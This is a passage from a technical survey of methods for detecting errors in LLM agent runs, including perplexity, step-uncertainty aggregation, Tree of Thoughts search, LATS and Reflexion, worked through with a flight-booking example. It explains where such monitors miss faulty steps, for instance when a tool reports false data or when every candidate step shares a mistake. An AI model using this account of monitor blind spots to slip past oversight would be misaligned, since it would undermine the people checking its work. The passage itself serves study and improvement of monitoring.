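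False tool results are harder to detect because they make the context itself wrong. Xu and colleagues replayed correct action sequences in their simulated shop and changed the result of one order lookup. They replaced it with an error message, gave the order a false status, or swapped the payment method's ID for one that didn't belong to the customer. Then they measured how the model Qwen3-8B would choose its next action.

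The error message changed the model's preferred action in 28 cases, either at that step or a later one. In 16 of them, the new choice was to read the data again, which was a sensible response. The false status changed the preferred action in 15 cases, but never to a check. In 9 of them, the new choice was a tool that modifies data.

The entropy over actions gave little warning of this. Its median was about 0.005 even with the correct result, so the model was almost certain to begin with. In 20 cases, the model showed some doubt when it saw the true status, and in 8 of these the false status made it nearly certain. The false payment identifier never changed the preferred action, and it raised the entropy by at most 0.002 where the model was already almost certain.

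A monitor could instead measure how improbable the tool's result is. Xu and colleagues scored this by comparing the result's probability given the whole conversation with its probability given only the tool's description. The false payment identifier raised the score in 30 of the 31 cases where the real one had appeared earlier, and in none of the 6 where it hadn't. The false status raised it in 26 of 46 cases, which is close to chance. So this kind of check mainly finds results that contradict something already written in the conversation. The experiment covers one model and one type of lookup, and it measures the model's next choices along a fixed sequence rather than the outcome of a live run.

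The flight booking could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the tool that reads the airline's page drops the prefix "non", so the agent sees "Basic, refundable, €140". Choosing Basic is now reasonable given what the agent sees, even though the fare is not refundable, and the model might give it a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.55. The perplexity of the five-token command would then fall from 1.15 to 1.02, well below the example threshold of 1.10, so the step would no longer be flagged. Checking the probability of the tool's result would probably not help either, since nothing earlier in the conversation contradicts it.

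Now suppose the tool reports the page correctly but the agent misreads it and writes "Basic is refundable" in its thought, so this time the step is faulty. Any doubt the model had would appear at the word "refundable". When the agent then writes the command, its own sentence supports choosing Basic, so the perplexity of the command may again be close to 1. That sentence is still in the context when the agent pays.

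### Why good step scores can give a bad run score

As the earlier example of a ten-step run showed, calibrated confidence at each step doesn't settle how often the whole run is right, because that also depends on where the errors fall. For two steps, Lin and colleagues give an exact formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of getting each step right and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes:

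P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If an agent has 80% confidence in each of two steps and is right 80% of the time on each, the probability that both are right is 0.64 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is 80% if the errors always occur in the same runs (ρ = 1), 64% if they are independent (ρ = 0) and 60% if they never occur in the same run (ρ = −0.25). Multiplying the two confidences gives 64% in every case. The step scores contain no information about ρ, so calibrating each step separately cannot provide it.

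Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld with the open model Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from the goal, according to a planner built into the simulation. The prediction from multiplying the accuracy of each step was that 49.0% of runs would still be free of errors after 20 steps, but 62.2% were. After 50 steps, the prediction was 13.9% and the actual figure was 27.4%. The predictions were too low because errors clustered in the same runs. If an agent overstates its confidence at each step, the product of those confidences can instead be too high.

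Agents can recover from mistakes, so even a perfect estimate of the chance that every step is right would not equal the chance of success.

Averaging avoids multiplication but has problems of its own. Oh and colleagues averaged uncertainty over whole runs on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and used the result to predict failure. The average negative log-probability, which is the logarithm of perplexity, had the following AUROCs:

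| Model | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.469 | 0.645 |

Kimi-K2.5 failed only 3.5% of the telecom tasks, so its 0.645 is based on very few failures. Average uncertainty also changed similarly over the course of successful and failed runs. In telecom, it even fell more steeply toward the end of failed runs. Oh and colleagues argue that such averages ignore how agents resolve uncertainty during a run. An agent that is unsure about a date and asks the user has done the right thing, but its doubt before asking still raises the average.

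### SAUP and UProp

Two methods try to combine step scores more carefully. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step a weight according to how far the agent seems to have strayed from the task. With Uᵢ as the uncertainty of step i, Wᵢ as its weight and N as the number of steps, the score of a run is:

U = √((1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²)

Uᵢ is the logarithm of the perplexity of the thought and action together. Squaring the values gives large ones more influence than an ordinary average does. If four steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.20, while this formula gives 0.26 with equal weights. Doubling the weight of the last step raises the score to 0.51.

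The weights come from two distances, which a small language model computes. One is between the user's question and everything the agent has done so far, and the other is between the agent's latest step and the result it got back. A statistical model then uses the sequence of distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track. This model needs training examples that people have labelled.

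Zhao, Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on agents that answered questions with the help of a search tool. These are some of the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

| Agent and questions | One step only | All steps, equal weights | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.664 | 0.717 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3 70B, StrategyQA | 0.557 | 0.629 | 0.783 |
| GPT-4o, StrategyQA | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.809 |
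| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.778 |

Using all steps helped in every row, and adding the weights usually helped further, except with GPT-4o on HotpotQA. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from uncertainty, because Zhao and colleagues did not test the distances alone. An agent that drifts from the question may give a wrong answer however probable its words are. The weights would probably help less in the booking example, where the agent stays on topic and buys the right flight at the wrong fare. SAUP still depends on the step scores, so a wrong step with a perplexity of 1.02 adds little to the total unless its weight is very large.

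Duan and colleagues introduced UProp in 2025 to isolate the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. According to Lin and colleagues, the method samples alternative paths through the task and compares the agent's probabilities for its next action across them. It makes this comparison for every decision and adds up the results.

As a simplified example, suppose that the agent has a 90% chance of choosing Basic after one series of searches and a 90% chance of choosing Flex after another. Averaged over both paths, the probabilities are 50:50, with an entropy of 0.69. Within each path the entropy is only 0.33. The difference of 0.37 measures how much the decision depends on the path. If the agent were split 50:50 on both paths, as one would expect when the two options are equally good, the difference would be zero. This addresses the problem of harmless doubt, but UProp needs many samples,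 and an agent can't buy a ticket several times to see what happens next. Sampling also won't reveal a false fare field if the agent reads the same page on every path.

### A baseline that only counts steps

Lin and colleagues did not test SAUP or UProp on their own recorded runs. They asked agents for two numbers at every step, the confidence in the current action and the chance that the whole task would succeed. They then compared these with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone, using nothing that a live monitor wouldn't have. These are the AUROCs for predicting success:

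| Agent and task | Stated chance of success | Product of stated step confidences | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, successful runs end early while failing ones tend to continue toward the 50-step limit, so a run that has reached step 40 will probably fail. The Llama agent's stated chance of success was misleading because it tended to be higher in the runs that failed. The product of step confidences did much better, but it shrinks with every step, so part of its success may come from reflecting the length of the run.

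Step number is a weaker baseline when most runs have a similar length. On HotpotQA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro took only 2.7 steps on average, step number had an AUROC of 0.495, and both of the agent's own scores ranked the runs better.

In the ALFWorld runs, the two agents were also confident when they first went wrong, with an average confidence of 0.86 and 0.84 in their action at that step. Only 10% and 8% of the runs with an error succeeded. In about 60% of them, the agent got back to where it had been, measured by the planner's distance to the goal, but it had used too many of its 50 steps.

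These results show that a perplexity score for a run needs to be compared with a simple step count, especially if the score grows with the number of steps. They don't show that perplexity would do worse than the step count, because they all use stated confidence.

### What perplexity is still good for

Ranking steps for review requires much less than detecting every error. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated or reflect every error, as long as uncertain steps are wrong more often than confident ones. In the SLATE data, a reviewer who checked the 103 steps with an entropy above 1.28 would find 86 errors, compared with about 62 in 103 steps picked at random. The reviewer would miss the other 263 errors, most of them in steps with low entropy.

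When an agent's token probabilities are available, perplexity can provide a similar ranking with almost no extra computation, and in ReDAct it was better than chance. The results on invented values show that this modest advantage can disappear on unfamiliar tasks, so a developer would need to test perplexity on labelled steps from the agent's own work.

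## Tree of Thoughts: judging a step against its alternatives

Tree of Thoughts compares the step an agent wrote with others it could have written, whereas perplexity uses only the step it wrote. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) designed the method for problems where one bad early choice can rule out a solution, and where a model that writes straight through to an answer never reconsiders that choice.

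### The algorithm

A "thought" in this method is one piece of a solution, such as a line of arithmetic or a plan for a paragraph. A state is the problem plus the thoughts so far. The search repeats four operations:

1. Propose: the model reads a state and writes several possible next thoughts.
2. Evaluate: the model scores each resulting state separately, or compares them all and votes for the best. It usually does this several times, and a program combines the results.
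3. Select: the program keeps the best states and drops the rest.
4. Go deeper or back up: the program extends the states it kept, or returns to an earlier one.

The last operation depends on the type of search. Breadth-first search extends all the kept states by one thought at a time and never returns to a dropped one. Depth-first search follows the most promising state until it reaches a solution or a state that the evaluator rates as hopeless. Then it goes back one level and tries the next option.

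The evaluator can be the same language model as the one that makes the proposals, with a different prompt.

### A branch in the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them with basic arithmetic, using each number once. Every thought is one operation, which replaces two numbers with their result. The evaluator then judges whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". With 4, 9, 10 and 13, part of the search could go like this:

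| Level | Operation | Numbers left | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Impossible |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Maybe |
| 2 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | Impossible |
| 2 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | Sure |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved |

Both operations at level 2 continue from 6, 9 and 13.

The evaluator tries a few combinations before it picks a label. For 10, 13 and 13, it might try 10 + 13 + 13 = 36 and (13 − 10) × 13 = 39, then answer "impossible". That label is correct, but two failed attempts don't prove it. "Sure" is more reliable because the evaluator has normally found a solution before giving that label. The "maybe" for 6, 9 and 13 could have been "sure", since 6 × (13 − 9) = 24.

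On 100 hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its reasoning in one go. With Tree of Thoughts, it solved 45% when it kept one state per level and 74% when it kept five. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models are trained to consider alternatives in their own reasoning.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) suggests that a monitor can't simply read the alternatives from that reasoning. It reconstructed search trees from what models wrote while choosing moves in a board game, then tried to predict the moves from the trees. It found that the models did not act on the deeper parts of their search. An agent may therefore write down a good reason to avoid a step and take the step anyway.

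### Search for agents that act

An agent also needs to know what its actions lead to. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, extended tree search to agents with a method called LATS. Each state now includes the actions so far and their observations. LATS executes several candidate actions from the same state, then scores each result with this formula:

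V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

LM(s) is the model's rating of the run so far. SC(s), the self-consistency score, is higher if the model proposed the same action several times, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. LATS follows promising branches to the end of the task and uses the outcome to update the values along the path.

On HotpotQA, LATS with GPT-3.5 answered 63% of questions correctly, compared with 32% for a single ordinary run and 38% for the best of many. But the test environment provided feedback on whether each answer was right, which wouldn't be available in deployment. In WebShop, a simulated store, LATS bought a fully suitable product for 38% of instructions, compared with 32% for the best of 30 ordinary runs.

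*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applied a simpler search to websites. The agent samples 20 responses at each state and tries the five most frequent actions. The evaluator judges from screenshots of the run whether the task is complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0). It does this 20 times, and the average is the state's score. The program always continues from the state with the highest score. On the 812 tasks of WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2%.

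*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) reached 54.6% on WebArena with the same model. Most of the difference does not come from search itself. On 155 of the tasks, the agent solved 85 when it generated several candidate actions per step but did not backtrack. Adding a basic tree search reduced this to 80, and better rules for selecting actions and returning to earlier pages raised it to 93. The drop of five tasks could be chance, but it shows that search doesn't automatically help.

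### Turning the search into an alarm

None of these methods raises an alarm. They return a solution or the next action, and a low score only means that the program drops a state. There are, however, at least three ways to get an alarm from the search. Let V(a) be the value of a candidate step a, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a* be the step the agent chose:

| Alarm | Condition |
|---|---|
| Low score | V(a*) is below a threshold θ |
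| Gap | The best alternative scores more than δ above a* |
| Backtracking | The search abandons the branch that begins with a* and continues from an earlier state |

The gap alarm works only if the agent chooses its own steps while the search runs alongside. If the search picks the highest-scoring step, the gap is always zero.

In the booking example, suppose that the agent has seen the fares and wants to select Basic. Here are invented scores from two evaluators, one of which checks the fare rules against the user's request:

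| Candidate for step 3 | Checks the fare rules | Overlooks the fare rules |
|---|---|---|
| Select Basic (the agent's choice) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Select Flex | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Return to the list of flights | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Let θ be 0.3 and δ be 0.4. With the evaluator that checks the rules, Basic triggers the low-score alarm, and its gap of 0.8 to Flex triggers the gap alarm. If the search follows the Basic branch anyway, entering the passenger's details also scores about 0.1, so the search goes back and tries Flex. This triggers the backtracking alarm at step 4, one step before the payment. With the evaluator that overlooks the rules, Basic has the highest score and no alarm goes off.

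Tree of Thoughts handles harmless doubt better than perplexity does. When the agent can't decide between two equally good fares, a good evaluator gives both a high score, so no error is flagged.

Backtracking is a poor sign that a run will fail. In Dihan and colleagues' tests, about 40% of the successful runs had backtracked at least once, so an alarm that predicted failure after any backtrack would have wrongly flagged all of those runs. Many of the alarms may still have correctly identified a bad step, since the agent could have gone back to correct a real mistake.

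In LATS, leaving a branch doesn't even mean that its score is low. The program chooses between branches by this number:

V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

N(s) is how often the search has visited the branch, N(p) is how often it has visited the state above, and w controls how much it explores. Suppose that one branch has a value of 0.6 after four visits and another has 0.5 after one. With five visits to the state above and w = 1, the totals are 1.23 and 1.77. The search moves to the second branch, despite its lower value, because it has visited that branch less often. An alarm that treats backtracking as a sign of error would have to ignore such moves in LATS.

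A monitor also needs the score before the agent executes the action, so that it can warn in time. LATS and Koh and colleagues' agent both execute an action before they evaluate the result, so an alarm about the payment would come after the money had gone. In Koh and colleagues' agent, the new state first inherits the previous state's score and gets its own only if the search returns to it. WebOperator scores candidate actions before it executes them.

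The studies of LATS, WebOperator and Koh and colleagues' agent measure how many tasks the agents solve, not how many alarms of this kind would be false. The best available evidence on false alarms comes from tests of evaluators.

### How accurate the evaluator needs to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate an evaluator must be for tree search to outperform re-ranking, where the model writes several complete solutions and the evaluator picks one. To control the accuracy, they built an artificial evaluator from the correct answers. It gave the true score with probability τ and the reverse otherwise.

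On math problems, where the true score is 0 or 1, τ is also the evaluator's AUROC. The evaluator ranks a right solution above a wrong one if it scores both correctly, which happens with probability τ². If it reverses exactly one score, which happens with probability 2τ(1 − τ), the solutions tie, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore τ² + τ(1 − τ) = τ.

Tree search did worse than re-ranking when τ was 0.8 or lower. Its results improved sharply at 0.9, and Chen, White and colleagues concluded that tree search is clearly better only when the evaluator is at least 90% accurate.

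They then gave real language models pairs of right and wrong programs and counted how often the right one scored higher. Spider and Bird are sets of questions that the model must translate into database queries, while GSM8K contains math problems:

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with results of running the program | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
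| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

Running the programs helped GPT-3.5 Turbo most with database queries. CodeLlama-13B, for example, had often preferred queries that didn't run. But tree search with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the execution results solved 66.0% of the Spider questions, compared with 67.0% for re-ranking. When a wrong beginning got a high score, the search tended to explore little else.

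The 90% figure is the accuracy an evaluator needs for tree search to beat a simpler way of solving problems. It doesn't carry over directly to monitoring, where a less accurate evaluator could still help a reviewer decide which steps to check first. But judging a step in the middle of a run may be harder than this test. Chen, White and colleagues had the model finish each partial program before scoring it, because evaluators struggled with unfinished ones in a preliminary study.

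A second team came to a different conclusion about what matters most. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, combined proposers and evaluators of different sizes. These are their results on the Game of 24:

| Model that proposes steps | Evaluator | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Gemma 2B | 10.8% |
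| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 33.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 33.8% |

They concluded that the proposals matter more than the evaluator. The two findings are compatible, because Chen, White and colleagues used only one model for proposals. The evaluator also made a large difference in this table when it was as weak as Gemma 2B. A monitor can't change the agent it supervises, so the more relevant result for monitoring is that the 70B model was hardly a better judge than the 8B one. Switching to a larger evaluator may not improve the alarms much.

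Later studies tested evaluators trained for the task. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) used one that estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, and another that predicts whether each step is correct. Both helped when the search produced a single solution per problem. But when it produced 32, it found a correct one less often than sampling 32 solutions without search. On the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, search was behind by about 20 percentage points with the first evaluator and nearly 30 with the second.

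In searches that generated 64 candidates at each step and kept eight, Yu and colleagues traced most failures to the evaluator. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the evaluator at some step ranked all the candidates that could still have led to the right answer too low to keep. To identify those candidates, they had the model continue from every candidate 4 or 16 times, so they may have missed some. The result means that sound steps often score below faulty ones, so a monitor with a threshold that catches the faulty steps would also raise many false alarms.

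The original method had a similar weakness. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes labelled a correct partial crossword solution as impossible because it contained a rare word. For example, it treated "agend", an old form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". A monitor based on such labels would flag correct steps because they were unusual.

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score individual steps. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that tree search with a PRM was no better than picking the best of several complete solutions, although it used much more computation. The PRM's scores also became less reliable as a solution progressed. If this also holds for agents, the low-score alarm would be least reliable late in a run, when an agent typically makes a payment.

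The evaluators in these tests were small or are now old, and they mostly judged math and code. A current frontier model would probably do better. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a large gap between the answers evaluators picked and the best available, but also signs that evaluators improve with scale. However, frontier models from 2026 found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues gave them.

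For web agents, Koh and colleagues measured how much success depends on the evaluator by exchanging it on 200 tasks with visual content:

| Evaluator | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one verdict | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 verdicts | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 verdicts | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own check for success | 43.5% |

Averaging helped a lot, which means that much of the error in a single verdict was random. A monitor could also average several verdicts, though this would take more calls. Averaging can't fix a mistake that the evaluator makes every time, such as overlooking the fare rules. Even with the benchmark's own check as the evaluator, the agent left more than half of the tasks unsolved. That check recognizes only finished tasks, so it can't guide the agent through the earlier steps. Each run was also limited to five actions.

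### When all the alternatives are wrong

The gap alarm requires at least one candidate that is better than the agent's choice. Suppose each proposal for step 3 has a 60% chance of ignoring the user's wish for a refundable ticket. If the proposals were independent, the chance that all three ignore it would be 0.6³, or about 22%. But they all come from the same model and context. If the agent has already written "Basic is refundable" in its thought, every proposal may rely on that sentence, and the chance could be close to 100%.

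Models also repeat themselves when they haven't made a mistake. Dihan and colleagues found that many candidate actions for a web page were identical or had the same effect. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) starts from this kind of repetition and measures it in searches where a small Llama model wrote 20 continuations for each state. Three proposals may therefore contain only one or two distinct alternatives.

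To get more variety, WebOperator changes the context for each proposal, for example by including more or less of the run's history. It also merges equivalent actions. Together, these changes increased the number of tasks solved from 82 to 85 out of 155. They might help more when one of the proposals leaves out the part of the history that contains the misleading sentence, but the study did not test this.

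The formula in LATS can make a shared mistake worse because it gives higher scores to actions that the model proposes often. Suppose Flex is the right fare, but four of five proposals are Basic and one is Flex, so SC is 0.8 for Basic and 0.2 for Flex. The model's own rating favors Flex, by 0.6 to 0.4. With λ = 0.5, Basic gets (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6 and Flex gets (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4, so the wrong fare scores higher even though the model rated the right one higher.

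Even when the candidates vary, the best of them can be wrong. Suppose the airline sells two fares for this flight, Basic and Basic Plus, and neither is refundable. The agent should look for another flight or ask the user, but the model proposes only the two fares. If they score 0.10 and 0.15, the gap is too small to trigger the gap alarm. Voting has a similar problem because the evaluator has to choose one of the candidates. If Basic Plus gets all five votes, the result looks like strong support for a faulty step.

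The low-score alarm would work here if the evaluator scores each candidate against the task and not just against the other candidates. A developer could also add a few standard options to every list, such as going back or asking the user. If the evaluator reads the fare rules, one of these options would score much higher than either fare and trigger the gap alarm.

No choice of candidates helps if the tool has misreported the fare rules, because the evaluator reads the same false page as the agent.

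### What the search costs

Consider a full search for the six-step booking, with three proposals per state, three scorings per proposal and five states kept at each level. One model call can return all three proposals for a state:

| Level | States to extend | Proposal calls | Candidates | Scoring calls | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 30 |
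| 3 to 6, each | 5 | 5 | 15 | 45 | 50 |

The total is 240 calls (10 + 30 + 4 × 50), compared with six for an agent that makes one call per step. If each proposal needs its own call, the total is 288.

A monitor can follow the agent's own path instead of keeping five states. Comparing each step with its alternatives then takes ten calls per step, or 60 for the booking. The low-score alarm needs only 18 calls if it scores just the agent's choice, three times per step. But without alternatives there is no tree, and the monitor is simply a model that grades each step.

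The time and computation that tree search needs vary a lot between studies. In Chen, White and colleagues' tests, it took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods, mainly because the model had to finish so many partial programs. Koh and colleagues report that their search made up to 20 times as many model calls as an ordinary agent. Zhou and colleagues report that LATS used an average of about 173,000 tokens for each HotpotQA question it solved. WebOperator needs much less computation. It generated 31 actions per task, compared with 9 for the basic agent, not counting the calls to score them.

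Wei and colleagues branch only where the agent's entropy is high, which saves calls but skips the steps where the agent is confidently wrong.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A program solving a puzzle can go back a step by deleting some text, but an agent that has paid for a ticket can't return to the state before the purchase. Zhou and colleagues say that one of the main limitations of LATS is its assumption that earlier states can be restored. In WebShop, the agent could try each instruction up to 30 times because the purchases weren't real.

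One solution is to search in a copy of the environment. Koh and colleagues could do this because WebArena runs its own versions of the websites. To return to an earlier state, their program resets the site and repeats the actions that led there. Ordinary users have no copy of an airline's booking system, and even a good copy could show outdated fares. Repeating the actions also doesn't always reproduce the same state, as Liu and Lu's replays showed.

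WebOperator works on the live site but tests the route back to an earlier page in a second browser tab. Before each action on that route, it compares the page with the version it saved on the first visit, and it abandons the attempt if the two don't match. On a site that changes constantly, it may never get back and has to continue step by step like an ordinary agent. Actions in the second tab can also have real effects, such as making a payment, because the tab normally uses the same account and server as the first.

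Another option is to simulate the result of an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators for text-based agents, describes a method called RAP in which the same language model chooses actions and predicts their results. On puzzles about stacking blocks, a model with 33 billion parameters using RAP did better than GPT-4 did without search. An airline's website is harder to predict than blocks, which follow simple rules, because it depends on data that the model can't see. Zhou and colleagues point out that RAP is limited to tasks where the model can predict the next state accurately.

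Prediction errors also add up. If each predicted page has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that five in a row are right is 77%. The simulation may also repeat the agent's own errors. If the agent has wrongly treated Basic as refundable, it will probably predict a confirmation page for a refundable ticket, and the simulation would support the mistake. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, LWM-Planner extracts important facts from earlier interactions and uses them in its predictions. If it had recorded that Basic is non-refundable, the simulation could reveal the problem.

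The third approach is to search freely among reversible actions and postpone irreversible ones. WebOperator uses simple rules to recognize what it calls destructive actions, meaning those that change stored data. Before a click, it treats most buttons as potentially destructive and links as safe. Afterwards, it checks the type of request the browser sent and counts the action as destructive if the request submits, changes or deletes data rather than only retrieving it. After a destructive action, it discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page.

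WebOperator's own check found that only about 37% of the actions it had flagged in advance were destructive, and not all of those were irreversible. In the booking example, selecting the fare, submitting the passenger's details and paying could all count as destructive, although the agent can still undo the first two. If selecting Basic resets the tree, the search can no longer return to the fare page, so it can't raise a backtracking alarm about step 3 when one would be useful.

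Misses are more dangerous than false alarms here. A link that cancels a booking as soon as someone clicks it would pass the advance check, because WebOperator treats links as safe. The later check might detect the change, but the booking would already be cancelled.

For a known task, a developer can write the rules by hand. Koh and colleagues expect such rules to be highly accurate, for example where certain pages are off limits. For the booking agent, one rule could be to run the comparison only when the next action is a payment. The candidates would be to pay, to go back and change the fare, or to ask the user. Scoring each three times would take nine calls instead of 240. The evaluator would still have to notice that the ticket in the basket is non-refundable.

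## Reflexion: the agent's written critique of its own failures

Shinn, Labash and Gopinath (2023) designed *Reflexion* so that agents could learn from their mistakes without any retraining. When an attempt fails, a language model writes down what went wrong, and the agent starts again with that note in its context. Reflexion works with one whole attempt at a time, whereas tree search compares several candidate steps.

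### The loop

1. The actor attempts the task. In the original experiments with tools, this is a ReAct agent.
2. The evaluator decides whether the attempt has failed. Its output is a single bit, success or failure.
3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the run and writes a short critique. Its prompt contains two examples of failed runs with good critiques.
4. The memory stores the critique. It normally holds the last three.
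5. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with the stored critiques in its context.

The loop ends when the agent succeeds, runs out of attempts or stops improving. Shinn and colleagues write the third step as

reflection = LLM(sₜ, rₜ, [a₀, o₀, …, aₜ, oₜ], mem)

where sₜ is the current state, the a's and o's are the actions and observations, and mem is the memory. The term rₜ is the evaluator's output, which at this point always means "failed". The failure is therefore an input to the critique.

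In one ALFWorld example from the Reflexion paper, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, picked up the mug, then went to desk 2 and tried twice to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its critique, the agent blamed the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

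The critique helped by giving the lamp's location, but its diagnosis missed the actual mistake. The agent had been standing next to both objects and could have used the lamp immediately. A critique can therefore improve the next attempt without identifying the faulty step, so a higher success rate after critiques is weak evidence that they locate errors correctly.

### The results from 2023

On 134 ALFWorld tasks, an agent using GPT-3 solved 63% on the first attempt. With Reflexion, it had solved 97% after 12 attempts, compared with 75% when it started over without writing critiques. Both versions used the same rule to end a failing attempt, so the 22-point difference measures how much the critiques helped with retrying, not how well the agent detected errors.

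On 100 questions from HotpotQA, the agent's accuracy rose from 32% to 54% (51% in the paper's abstract) over seven attempts. Without critiques, it started at 34%, and retrying solved no additional questions. A program compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent tried again only if it was wrong. A question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so further attempts could not lower the score.

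Reflexion's best-known result is on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes Python functions from descriptions. GPT-4 solved 80% of the problems in one attempt and 91% with Reflexion. The agent had no access to the benchmark's tests and wrote up to six of its own, which makes this experiment the most similar to real use.

Reflexion failed on WebShop, the simulated store. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at 100 shopping requests because the agent wasn't improving and its critiques weren't useful. They think the task requires more varied exploration than the agent could do.

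### What detects the failure

In none of the successful experiments did the critique discover that something was wrong. In HotpotQA it was the comparison with the correct answer, which nobody has in deployment. In ALFWorld, the simulator reported after every action whether the task was complete, and a simple rule decided when to give up on an attempt. The rule triggers a critique if the agent repeats the same action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. (When they sorted failures by cause, Shinn and colleagues used a stricter count, in which two identical actions in a row with the same response were enough.)

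This rule already works as a monitor without a language model. It detects loops and long runs, which are common signs of failure in ALFWorld. Lin and colleagues' step count did well there for the same reason.

For programming, the agent's own tests raise the alarm. Shinn and colleagues report how often those tests misjudged a program:

| Problems | GPT-4, one attempt | With Reflexion | Wrong programs among those that passed | Correct programs among those that failed |
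|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

The last column shows the share of false alarms, counting a failed test as an alarm. On MBPP in Python, 59% of the alarms were false, a precision of 41%. Shinn and colleagues consider false alarms the smaller problem because the agent can still realize that the test is wrong and keep its program. But when a wrong program passes the tests, the agent submits it without writing a critique. The researchers blame such misses for Reflexion doing worse than a single attempt on MBPP in Python.

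They also removed the tests and the critiques in turn, using the 50 Rust problems:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 60% |
| Critiques without tests | 52% |
| Tests without critiques | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

Without tests, the agent had no way to check whether its program was already correct, and it made harmful changes. With tests but no critiques, it detected failures but didn't produce working fixes. Each eight-point gap is only four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but the pattern fits the design, in which the evaluator detects the failure and the critique helps to repair it.

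None of these evaluators would catch the error in the flight booking. The agent takes six steps, repeats nothing and gets a confirmation, and there is no correct answer to compare the result with. Reflexion would therefore write no critique until the user complained. The closest equivalent to a unit test would be a check, such as "the fare in the basket is refundable", that the agent writes before it starts and a program runs before the payment.

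### Who reviews, and when

Many later methods are also called reflection, but they review the agent's work at a different point than Reflexion does, or use a different reviewer. Both differences affect whether a monitor could use the review.

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model drafts an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. It stops early if its own feedback indicates that nothing needs fixing, so the method relies on the model to detect its own errors. But on grade-school math, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its answers, although about a quarter of them were wrong.

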